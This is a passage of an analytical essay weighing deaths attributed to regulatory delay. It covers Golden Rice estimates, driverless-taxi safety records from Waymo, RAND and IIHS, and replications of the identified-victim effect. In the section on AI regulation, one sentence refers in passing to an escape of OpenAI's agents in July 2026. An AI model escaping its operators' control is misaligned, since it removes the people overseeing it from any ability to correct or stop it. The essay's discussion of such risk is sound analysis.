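The WHO's standard conversion rate for beta carotene from plants is 12 to 1, much less favourable than 3.8 to 1. With the WHO rate, the total falls to about 53,000, with a range of 36,000 to 71,000. Other changes to her inputs, made one at a time, have similarly large effects.

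| Change to Olvera's calculation | Child deaths, 2006–2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 106,000 |
| 12 micrograms of beta carotene needed for one of vitamin A | 53,000 |
| Protection in proportion to the vitamin A supplied | 54,000 |
| Both of these changes | 17,000 |
| 13 per cent of beta carotene survives storage | 40,000 |
| 20 to 25 per cent of beta carotene lost in cooking | 124,000 |
| Deficiency in India in line with a 2016–18 survey | 66,000 |
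| Deficiency deaths in India in line with Stein's figure | 49,000 |
| Indian farmers start in 2017 instead of 2009 | 37,000 |

The first change is the least convincing. The 12 to 1 rate is a general figure for vegetables, whose beta carotene is hard for the gut to extract, while the 3.8 to 1 rate was measured directly on Golden Rice. But that study used healthy adults, and the children in question often have gut infections and eat little fat, which both hinder absorption. The right rate for them may lie between the two.

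The change in storage losses is more serious. Olvera says that 65 per cent of the beta carotene survives three to six months of storage in the tropics, but the study she cites found about 60 per cent left after three weeks and 13 per cent after ten. She assumes that cooking destroys 40 per cent, while her source puts the loss at 20 to 25 per cent.

The Indian inputs matter most because India contributes three quarters of the total. Olvera assumes that 57 per cent of Indian children were deficient in vitamin A in 2000 and that this share fell each year by 2 per cent of its previous value, to about 40 per cent in 2017. She mentions in her notes a national survey from 2016 to 2018 that used newer methods and found 17.5 per cent. Changing the assumed decline to match the survey result halves the estimated Indian deaths.

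Olvera's inputs also imply that vitamin A deficiency caused nearly 700,000 child deaths in India in 2000. After allowing for capsules and the weaker trial results, they imply about 260,000 deaths in 2005, between three and four times the 71,600 that Wesseler and Zilberman took from Stein. If Stein's figure was right for 2005 and deaths then fell as fast as Olvera assumes, her total for India would drop from 79,000 to about 22,000.

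Even if the delay caused only 17,000 deaths, one of the lower estimates, it killed more children than thalidomide did, and their parents do not know that the delay played a part.

### Blinded children who die

Olvera also estimates that the delay blinded 210,000 to 425,000 children, on the basis that two to four times as many children go blind from vitamin A deficiency as die of it. She describes these children as "another" group, in addition to the dead, and Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) repeats that description. Yet Olvera and Reason both accept the WHO's estimate that half of the children who go blind die within a year, and those children should be counted among the deaths.

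The estimate of 106,000 deaths does not count anyone twice, because she calculates it without using blindness, but her total of seven to twelve million years of healthy life lost does. She adds 28 years for each child who dies to 21 for each child who goes blind, where the 21 years represent 35 years of life with a disability. But half of the blinded children never live those 35 years. Leaving them out of the second sum reduces the total to between five and seven million years.

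The number of blind children is hard to reconcile with the number of deaths. If 425,000 children went blind and half of them died, that would be more than 212,000 deaths, twice her total of 106,000 for all causes. Even the lower figure of 210,000 would mean that nearly every child the delay killed had first gone blind, but in the rest of her calculation many deficient children die of ordinary infections without losing their sight. Either the delay blinded far fewer than 210,000 children or it killed more than 106,000.

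### When a usable rice was ready

Both estimates start counting the delay early. Wesseler and Zilberman begin in 2002, the year by which people expected the first commercial varieties. But the version available then had so little beta carotene that, on Olvera's other assumptions, it would have met about 5 per cent of an Indian child's daily need for vitamin A. If the count starts in 2005 instead, a delay until 2012 loses about 1.43 million life-years, or 1.04 million with discounting.

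Olvera treats GR2E as ready by 2005, the year the richer plants appeared in a scientific journal. These were laboratory plants, and breeders still had to transfer the trait into local varieties and check that farmers would want to grow them. The Philippines registered its first such variety only in April 2022. Olvera uses the low beta carotene content of the rice this breeding produced, but her starting dates allow little time for the breeding.

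The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016, from research on Philippine rice farming, that breeding problems were the main cause of the delay. An earlier line of Golden Rice had yielded less than local varieties in trials, and they saw little evidence that activists had kept the rice out of the fields. PhilRice says that the current variety does not have this problem and yields five tons a hectare or more. If Stone and Glover are right, a government could not usefully have approved the rice in 2002 or 2005, and regulation did not cause the deaths up to then or for some years afterwards.

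Regulation may still have slowed the breeding. Wesseler and Zilberman call it the major stumbling block, and mention that regulators wanted breeders to remove marker genes that most scientists considered harmless, which took time and money. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes modified crops, reports a Philippine health expert's estimate that the safety assessment of such a crop takes 10 to 14 years. A rice that entered that process in 2005 would have finished it between 2015 and 2019, about when the approvals arrived. Much of the delay may therefore be common to all modified crops. Even if the rules are too strict, that would not show that a campaign against this particular rice killed anyone.

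The starting date changes the result more than almost any other input. If Indian farmers could have begun in 2017, the model gives about 10,000 Indian deaths by 2024 instead of 79,000. The lower figure is the right one for deaths that had already happened by 2024, but it understates the eventual loss because farmers would still have been adopting the seed then.

### How much activists and regulators are to blame

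Olvera blames a Greenpeace-led campaign for the deaths in her total, and Reason's headline blames Greenpeace alone. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to stop the campaign and suggested that it was committing a crime against humanity. But Olvera's model does not measure what Greenpeace did. It estimates how many children the rice might have saved, and she attributes all of their deaths to the campaign, much as Wesseler and Zilberman attribute all of India's reluctance to the opposition.

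The documented acts of obstruction are fewer. In August 2013 opponents uprooted a trial field in Camarines Sur in the Philippines, and ten years later one of them said they would do it again, according to Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised?* (2023). The court case that Greenpeace and MASIPAG brought has stopped planting since April 2024. Olvera calculates that Golden Rice would prevent about 130 deaths a year in the Philippines if it replaced all the rice grown there. That would be at most about 325 deaths in the first two and a half years of the court order, and probably far fewer, because the seed had only begun to spread.

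The Bangladeshi government has spent about nine years on an application that its own scientists support. Olvera estimates that Golden Rice could prevent about 270 deaths a year there, again if all domestic rice were Golden Rice. Over the whole period, the two countries together account for about 5,000 of the 106,000 deaths she estimates. Nearly all the rest are in places, above all India, where there is much weaker evidence that anybody blocked a finished product.

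Campaigners may have had a wider influence that does not appear in court records. Wesseler and Zilberman cite political scientists who found that groups opposed to modified crops strongly affected policy in developing countries. An Indian working group also recommended a ban on growing all modified food crops. This could have discouraged anyone from preparing Golden Rice for the Indian market. If so, Greenpeace and its allies would bear some responsibility for a large number of deaths, though nobody has estimated how many.

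### What vitamin A capsules already do

Governments can also give children vitamin A in high-dose capsules. These reach about three quarters of the children they are meant for worldwide, and Olvera counts only the deaths they fail to prevent. She assumes that capsules protect 70 per cent of the children who officially receive them. Golden Rice could add little in Bangladesh, where coverage is close to 90 per cent, but more in India, where it is only about 60 per cent.

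Trials of vitamin A capsules are also the only evidence that Golden Rice would save lives, because no trial of the rice has measured deaths. The old consensus was that capsules cut child mortality by 24 per cent. Then the largest trial, DEVTA, found a reduction of only about 4 per cent. Pooling the trials gives a reduction of 24 or 12 per cent, depending on how much weight DEVTA receives. An analysis of Indian data found that the link between capsules and lower mortality disappeared after adjusting for other differences between families. If capsules save fewer lives than people thought, Golden Rice would also save fewer.

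Wesseler and Zilberman point out that capsules, fortified food and better diets have been available for many years without ending vitamin A deficiency. Stein estimates that Golden Rice would save a disability-adjusted life year (DALY) in India for US$3 to US$19, much less than the alternatives cost. Seed that farmers can replant would also reach villages that health workers do not, so there is a good case for using Golden Rice alongside the alternatives.

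By Olvera's figures for 2024, raising India's coverage with vitamin A capsules from 60 to 90 per cent would prevent about 18,000 child deaths a year, while replacing all Indian rice with Golden Rice would prevent about 10,400. India could have given out the extra capsules without waiting for breeders, regulators or a court.

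## Driverless cars, where deaths on both sides can be counted

No country has grown enough Golden Rice for researchers to measure its effect on children. But driverless taxis have carried passengers in American cities since 2020, on the same streets as human drivers, so researchers can compare how many people are hurt per mile driven in crashes involving each kind of car. Officials can allow, restrict or ban driverless cars, and Americans have argued for a decade about how safe the cars must be before they are allowed.

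### RAND's case against waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND, examined how many lives would be lost by keeping automated cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. It compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. It did so across 500 hypothetical futures, which differed in how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved, and how safe ordinary cars became in the meantime. According to *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the study's model calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about these factors and does not forecast the factors themselves.

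RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its 500 futures. In the first, Americans can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, drive 80 per cent of all miles by 2060, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but they have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the 500 futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

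The number of lives saved in any year is the number of deaths that would otherwise have happened, multiplied by driverless cars' share of all miles and by how much safer they are. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that were 10 per cent safer and drove a tenth of all miles would save 370 lives a year, while cars that were 90 per cent safer and drove 80 per cent of miles would save nearly 27,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes decades after the release. In a simplified version of RAND's two futures, with the cars' share of driving growing steadily and other deaths staying level, the 2020 release also saves about twice as many lives as the 2040 release. The 15 years in which the early cars are still improving account for only about 7 per cent of the lives they save. Early release saves more lives mainly because people replace their cars slowly, and an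 earlier start lets safer cars become common sooner.

Waiting looks better if engineers can improve the cars without selling them. Suppose the cars became 90 per cent safer by 2025, before any were sold, and then took 30 years to account for 80 per cent of miles driven. In the simplified version, a release in 2025 would save about as many lives by 2070 as one in 2020. Kalra and Groves likewise found that waiting could save as many lives as an early release only if the cars improved rapidly without wide use. They thought this implausible, because the software learns from driving and small test fleets drive few miles.

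Their figures also leave out how the public reacts to crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband ran Nuro, a self-driving vehicle start-up, and said he had no influence on the report.

### What the cars have done since

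Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. Its cars drove 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver, and about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271 million, including about 50 million in the previous three months. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so at that rate Waymo's cars drive about one mile in 15,000.

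Waymo's own researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections, according to Harvey's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025).

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, released an independent comparison called *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) have submitted the paper to a journal. Companies report nearly every scrape, while human drivers report perhaps half of their crashes, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether each would have led a reasonable person to call the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. Waymo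 cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of those crashes, over about 50 million miles. The table compares these results with Waymo's own published figures.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes per million miles, Waymo | Crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes worth reporting to the police, 2021–24 | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
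| Teoh and colleagues, crashes with injuries, 2021–24 | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, crashes with injuries, to June 2026 | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, crashes with serious injuries or deaths, to June 2026 | 271 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Kalra and Groves had thought it implausible that driverless cars could become far safer than the average driver while driving a tiny fraction of American miles, but Waymo's cars did. Waymo solved an easier problem than the one they had in mind, however. Its taxis carried expensive sensors and kept to city streets it had mapped in advance, while a car sold to the public would have to handle any road its owner chose. Waymo also learned by driving on public roads, at first with safety drivers on board. Its record supports letting companies run small services early and weakens the argument that only mass sales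 can make the cars safe.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The human injury rate in the table is 3.77 in Waymo's comparison and 1.49 in that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo raises its figure to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis spend most of their time. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police records. They also leave out Waymo's most trivial crashes, which the company counts if anyone claimed an injury. Each method therefore applies a similar standard to both sides, and the two percentages are almost equal. Waymo still has 55 per cent fewer injury crashes in the pairing least favourable to it, which compares its own count of its crashes with the institute's rate for people, though the years and cities don't match exactly.

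Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' argument that comparing the taxis with the average driver mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking, because the human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that the average includes drunk and aggressive drivers, and say that whether the taxis drive as well as a person could is a different but equally legitimate question. To estimate the deaths caused by a delay, the average is the right comparison if the taxis replace average drivers. If they mostly replace sober professionals in new cars, the benefit is smaller.

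The injury figures are also biased because about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so they had nobody inside to hurt. Empty cars reduce injuries per crash, but they also add to traffic, which could offset some of that benefit. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

Average injury rates can also hide a particular fault, because a dangerous error that injures no one adds nothing to them. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry in November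 2026 into 2,895 Waymo cars, to find out why some still passed school buses with flashing red lights after the company had updated the software to prevent this. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street.

### Too few miles to count deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car in their data. Human drivers in the same places were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, with roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

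The 271 million miles Waymo's cars drove to June 2026 are more informative. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) says the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately. But Waymo's count of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone comes to only about three, so at most about three were fatal, unless the count is missing a police report. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. The cars probably cause fewer deaths, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

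The number of miles needed to show that driverless cars cause fewer deaths depends on how much safer they are. If they cause 75 per cent fewer deaths, about 400 million miles would probably be enough, and Waymo will reach that in early 2027 at its present pace. Confirming a 10 per cent reduction, RAND's threshold for early release, would take about 17 billion miles, more than sixty times Waymo's total. A regulator who adopted that threshold would have to rely on injuries and minor crashes and assume that deaths fall in proportion. Kalra and Groves acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had met a safety standard.

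On these figures, driverless taxis have so far saved about six lives at most. They have spared many more people an injury. In September 2026 Waymo estimated the number at "at least 841 people", assuming that each crash its cars had avoided would have hurt at least one person. Without the company's allowance for unreported crashes by human drivers, the figure would be about 510. Nobody can identify the people in either figure, though Waymo has a commercial reason to count them.

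### The pedestrian in San Francisco

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, an unidentified car hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the taxi's software wrongly classified this as a side impact, and the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her and causing serious injuries. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit with immediate effect (*Order of Suspension*, 2023). The suspension was indefinite, according to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* (2023).

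In the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, about 2,400 people died on American roads, based on the average for 2018 to 2024. No driverless car killed any of them. The injury of one identified victim, who survived, affected transport policy more during that time than all of those deaths did.

The regulator may still have been right. It acted partly because Cruise had failed to mention the dragging at a meeting the next morning, and a regulator that depends on a company's reports can't judge its cars if the company holds back the worst part. According to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, a law firm hired by Cruise found that executives had been adversarial towards regulators, and General Motors blamed poor leadership. Cruise's safety record was also uncertain. In 2023 its driverless cars had 38 crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought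 might be worth reporting to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo, but Cruise published no mileage, so the two companies' crash rates can't be compared.

The suspension probably caused few deaths in the short run. At the human rate, Cruise would have had to drive about 45 million miles without a fatal crash to save one life, and Waymo had driven only about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. The suspension did more harm to competition. Cruise's programme closed, as did Uber's after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Teoh and colleagues say that the two crashes were enough to close both programmes. Kalra had worried about this kind of backlash, but it did not stop the industry. Waymo kept its permits and greatly increased its mileage.

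### How much safer people want the cars to be

Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Experiments suggest that people do hold the cars to a higher standard, though seldom to perfection. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about one-hundredth of today's.

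Being four to five times as safe means causing 75 to 80 per cent fewer casualties. That is about the stricter standard that RAND warned against, and about the reduction in injuries that Waymo has achieved. Few technologies could achieve the hoped-for hundredfold reduction.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to find out why people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. They pointed to a general distrust of algorithms and to most people's belief that they drive better than average. People who think they are among the safest drivers will see no benefit in a car that is 10 per cent safer than the average one. They may be wrong about themselves, but a sober and attentive driver is safer than an average that includes drunk drivers, and would be taking a greater risk in such a car. Regulators also have a good reason to demand a wide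 margin, because a small one can't be confirmed in any reasonable number of miles.

People's survey answers about driverless cars may not match whether they ride in them. Infobae reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, and its passengers presumably consider the cars safe enough, or at least convenient enough, to use.

### Whether Congress cost lives

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who work at free-market think tanks, blame American road deaths partly on federal inaction. In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, that would have created national safety rules for automated cars and overridden some state rules. Safety campaigners said the public would become "crash test dummies", unions and trial lawyers also objected, and neither bill became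 law. From 2018 to 2024 more than 278,000 people died on American roads. Frazier and Thierer use the phrase "invisible graveyard" for such losses, but they concede that "we cannot pin the blame for all those deaths on AV opponents".

They don't estimate how many deaths the bills would have prevented, but RAND's assumptions allow a rough estimate. It assumes that Americans began buying automated cars in 2018, that the cars were 10 per cent safer at first and improved as in RAND's early-release future, and that their share of driving grew by two percentage points a year. The cars would then have prevented about 7,000 deaths by the end of 2024, or 2 to 3 per cent of road deaths in those years. If they had been 80 per cent safer from the first day, they would have prevented about 16,000. Both estimates are generous, because no company had such a car to sell. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 driverless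 miles in Phoenix in 2020, which doesn't suggest that Congress was holding back a finished product.

The argument is stronger for the years ahead. Waymo now has good evidence that its cars injure fewer people, and Infobae reports that some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to allow them because of traffic disruption and lost driving jobs. Officials who refuse a safer car for those reasons should count the injuries that result. If cars that caused 80 per cent fewer deaths drove a tenth of American miles, they would save roughly 3,200 lives a year. But Waymo would also need far more cars. Each of its cars covers about 50,000 miles a year, so a tenth of American driving would take about six million cars, and Waymo has about 4,000.

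### Which AI systems resemble cars

Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance," they write. This is a sensible rule for AI whose failures resemble car crashes. A program that reads scans or suggests doses makes mistakes often enough for us to count them, usually harms one patient at a time, and can be compared with doctors doing the same work. A hospital can try it on one ward, as Waymo tried its taxis in one city, and switch it off if patients do worse.

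Even for these products, the record so far can mislead, because every copy of a program shares the same faults. Human drivers don't all develop the same fault at once, but a bad update could make thousands of cars start passing stopped school buses on the same day, and millions of safe miles with the previous version would give no warning. Regulators of medical AI face the same problem when a company changes a model that many hospitals use.

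Real-world results can't do what Frazier and Thierer ask of them when a system might cause a catastrophe. After a run of trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. For Waymo's first 50 million miles, that rules out only fatal crash rates above about 2.7 times the human rate. Ruling out a 1 per cent chance that launching an AI system kills everyone would take about 300 comparable launches that didn't. Smaller accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, are evidence that something is wrong, as the school bus violations are. But Waymo's regulators can divide violations by miles and compare the result with human drivers, while nobody knows how many such escapes to expect before a catastrophe.

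## Experiments on identified and statistical victims

California suspended Cruise after one of its taxis dragged a woman, in a month when thousands of people died in ordinary crashes. People who think regulators neglect the victims of delay often explain such cases by the identified-victim effect, a tendency to help a particular person more readily than anonymous people in equal danger. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. Small and Loewenstein write in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003) that this money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

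Jessica's case can't show why people gave, because she was also very young, her rescue was national news, and donors knew that she was in danger at that moment. Many sick children are identified by name and photograph and receive no donations. To learn whether identification itself matters, researchers have to keep everything else the same.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible reasons for the effect. The first is that identified victims are more vivid. The second is that they are certain to be harmed, while statistical victims only might be. The third is that people judge their cases after the event, when it is easier to assign blame. The fourth is that an identified victim is the whole group at risk, so helping her saves one out of one, while a safety rule may save ten out of several million. Only the fourth reason, the proportion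 saved, got strong support.

### Victims chosen before or after the gift

Small and Loewenstein suspected that proportions did not fully explain the identified victim effect. Donors who are given a victim's name or face may be responding to that particular name or face, so the two researchers identified victims without revealing anything about them.

In their laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each began with $10 in tokens and drew a number. A lottery then took the tokens away from half of each group, and the students who had kept theirs could give some to one who had lost. Some givers drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others knew that they would draw it right after. Nobody learned whose number it was. Those who had already drawn it gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. The share who gave nothing was about the same in both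 groups.

The researchers then paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, and let them give some of the money to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. A letter described four needy families. In one version the charity had already chosen the family that would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version said which family would get it. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

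The families' need was the same in both letters, so the difference is hard to justify. It is also barely statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one as large about one time in twenty. Still, these two experiments are the closest test of Schelling's distinction, because they change only whether the victim is already a definite person.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give to help save either one sick child or eight. A new drug would cure the disease, but only if somebody raised 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, whether for one child or for eight. Some students learned nothing more about the children, and others learned their ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph.

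Students offered an average of 84 shekels to one child identified by age, name and photograph, and 47 to one anonymous child. For eight children, the averages were 43 shekels with photographs and 44 without. Identification raised offers only for the single child, and only when it included a photograph. A second study with 112 students and a third with real money produced similar results, and students reported the most distress when they read about one identified child.

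Each version of the first study had only about 30 readers, and the averages vary widely. Students who knew that the single child was two years old offered 26 shekels on average, just over half of what others offered to a child of unknown age. Knowing a child's age is unlikely to make people less generous, so differences of this size may be largely noise.

The students also offered about as much for one anonymous child as for eight, although the same sum would have saved eight times as many lives. This finding doesn't depend on the photographs, and it has held up better.

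### Telling people about the discrepancy

People who give too little to statistical victims might give more if someone pointed this out. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this idea in *Sympathy and callousness*, in the first of four experiments at a university in Pennsylvania. They paid 121 people $5 for a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children for famine relief in Africa. Some saw a picture and a short description of a hungry girl, and others read statistics about the famine. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example.

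| | Read about the girl | Read the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent, but it did so by halving their gifts to the girl. Gifts in response to the statistics barely changed.

The researchers worried that readers had taken "more" to mean "too much". In a second experiment, they gave the lesson to all 99 participants, but half read a version saying that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no difference. In the third, 159 people read about the girl, the statistics or both. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about the girl alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. In the fourth, 165 people first did arithmetic or described their feelings about words such as "baby", then read about either the girl or the statistics. Those who described their feelings and read about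 the girl gave $2.34 on average, and the other three groups averaged between $1.19 and $1.54.

Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for one person and does not create any for a crowd, but they had less direct evidence about sympathy itself. In the first experiment, people who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. The amount they gave was more closely related to their feelings, but with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

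The evidence that the lesson didn't raise gifts to statistical victims is weaker than the evidence that it lowered gifts to the girl. The groups were so small that the experiment would probably have missed a 50-cent increase in gifts to statistical victims. Small and colleagues also thought that deliberation might sometimes increase generosity, for instance towards foreigners, for whom people often feel little immediate sympathy.

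### Larger samples, smaller effects

In *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from separate studies into one average, a method called meta-analysis. The correlation between identification and help was 0.05, so identification explained a quarter of one per cent of the differences in how much people helped. An effect of that size would add about 20 cents to the average gift in a $5 experiment like those above, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues found in their first experiment. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims and under particular conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a poor child who was hardly to blame for her situation.

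Even 20 cents may be too high an estimate. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to reach about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely gifts vary, here about $2) to count as statistically significant. If identification added a tenth of a standard deviation, or 20 cents, only about one such experiment in fifteen would find a significant difference. An experiment would need about 3,100 people in total to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Any significant difference found with 30 people in each group would overstate the effect at least fivefold, so if journals mostly publish experiments that find a significant difference, the average of published results will be too high.

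Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that adjusts for publication bias. They found moderate evidence of such bias, and adjusting for it reduced the correlation from 0.05 to 0.002, equivalent to less than one cent in a $5 experiment. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

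They also repeated the 2006 research with a new sample and hypothetical donations. Identification explained .000 of the variation in gifts, with a 95 per cent interval from .000 to .003. That interval excludes anything like the original result but includes Lee and Feeley's average, which corresponds to .0025.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. They preregistered their plan, used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs, and recruited 2,003 Americans online, keeping 1,835 of them. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much they would give to one sick child or to eight. On average they offered about $3 whether or not they saw names and pictures, and no more for eight children than for one.

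The table converts the results into standard deviations. The figures for the early experiments are approximate.

| Source | Based on | Extra help for identified victims, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, first experiment, no lesson | about 60 people | 0.9 |
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | 76 students | 0.6 |
| Kogut and Ritov, one child, with or without a photograph | about 60 students | 0.5 |
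| Small and Loewenstein, house-building charity | 234 people | 0.3 |
| Lee and Feeley | 41 results | 0.1 |
| Majumder and colleagues | 1,835 people | less than 0.06 |
| Maier and colleagues, replication | one new experiment | 0, and at most about 0.1 |
| Maier and colleagues, reanalysis | the 41 results, adjusted | 0.004 |

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises the statistical method behind the reanalysis. The method averages over several models, including one that assumes an effect of exactly zero, so its result can be near zero even when a real effect exists. This is a good reason not to treat 0.002 as a measurement. But the three largest studies in the meta-analysis had results close to zero before any adjustment, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

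Both replications also used imaginary money, as Kogut and Ritov did when they first found the effect, whereas Small and her colleagues used real dollar bills. Majumder and colleagues concede that their $5 limit may have hidden some differences, because many people offered all of it. A better reason for caution than the imaginary money is that the two failed replications share an author, the psychologist Gilad Feldman, so they are less independent than they look. In a signed review of another manuscript, Feldman lists work by others with similar results, including three studies from 2021 by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 people from different countries, in which identification had no overall effect on any measure.

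The matter still seems unsettled. As of August 2026, FORRT's online atlas of replications listed only one attempt to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues, and one to replicate Kogut and Ritov's work, both of which failed. Neither team repeated Small and Loewenstein's experiments, which involved 310 people and used a definite but unknown victim.

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), the only new test from that year, had 16 language models decide, in nearly 52,000 trials, how much of $5 to give to a described individual or to a group. On average the models favoured the individual by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice Lee and Feeley's figure for people. Models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to favour the group, but telling ordinary models to reason step by step nearly tripled their preference for the individual. The models learned from human writing,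 which includes charity appeals and probably the published experiments, so their answers are not evidence about people. The results would matter to a charity or ministry that let such a model rank its applicants.

The average effect for people is therefore small and may be zero. A photograph of one poor child may still raise somewhat more money than a page of figures, but the early experiments no longer support the general claim that people care about named victims and ignore statistics.

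### From small gifts to regulatory decisions

A donor who has just received five dollars reads one appeal and has nothing to compare it with. An official deciding on a drug has to weigh the patients it might save against those it might harm, and comparing two groups changes how people choose.

*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) tested this in ten experiments with 9,187 people. Participants judged medical projects one at a time, rated two side by side, or had to choose between them. In some comparisons, one project would save three anonymous patients and the other a single identified patient. Erlandsson concluded that people do not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more statistical ones. Similarly, Kogut and Ritov found in another 2005 paper that people gave more to one identified child than to a group when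 they saw only one of the appeals, but gave equally when they saw both, and tended to choose the group when they could help only one or the other.

Erlandsson found that people would rather save fewer lives now than more lives later. His example compared four existing patients, whose treatment could start immediately, with six future patients, whose treatment would start a year later. This preference should help a campaign for a drug that sick people need today. It does much less for patients whom an undiscovered cure would save in 2040, because they are also far in the future.

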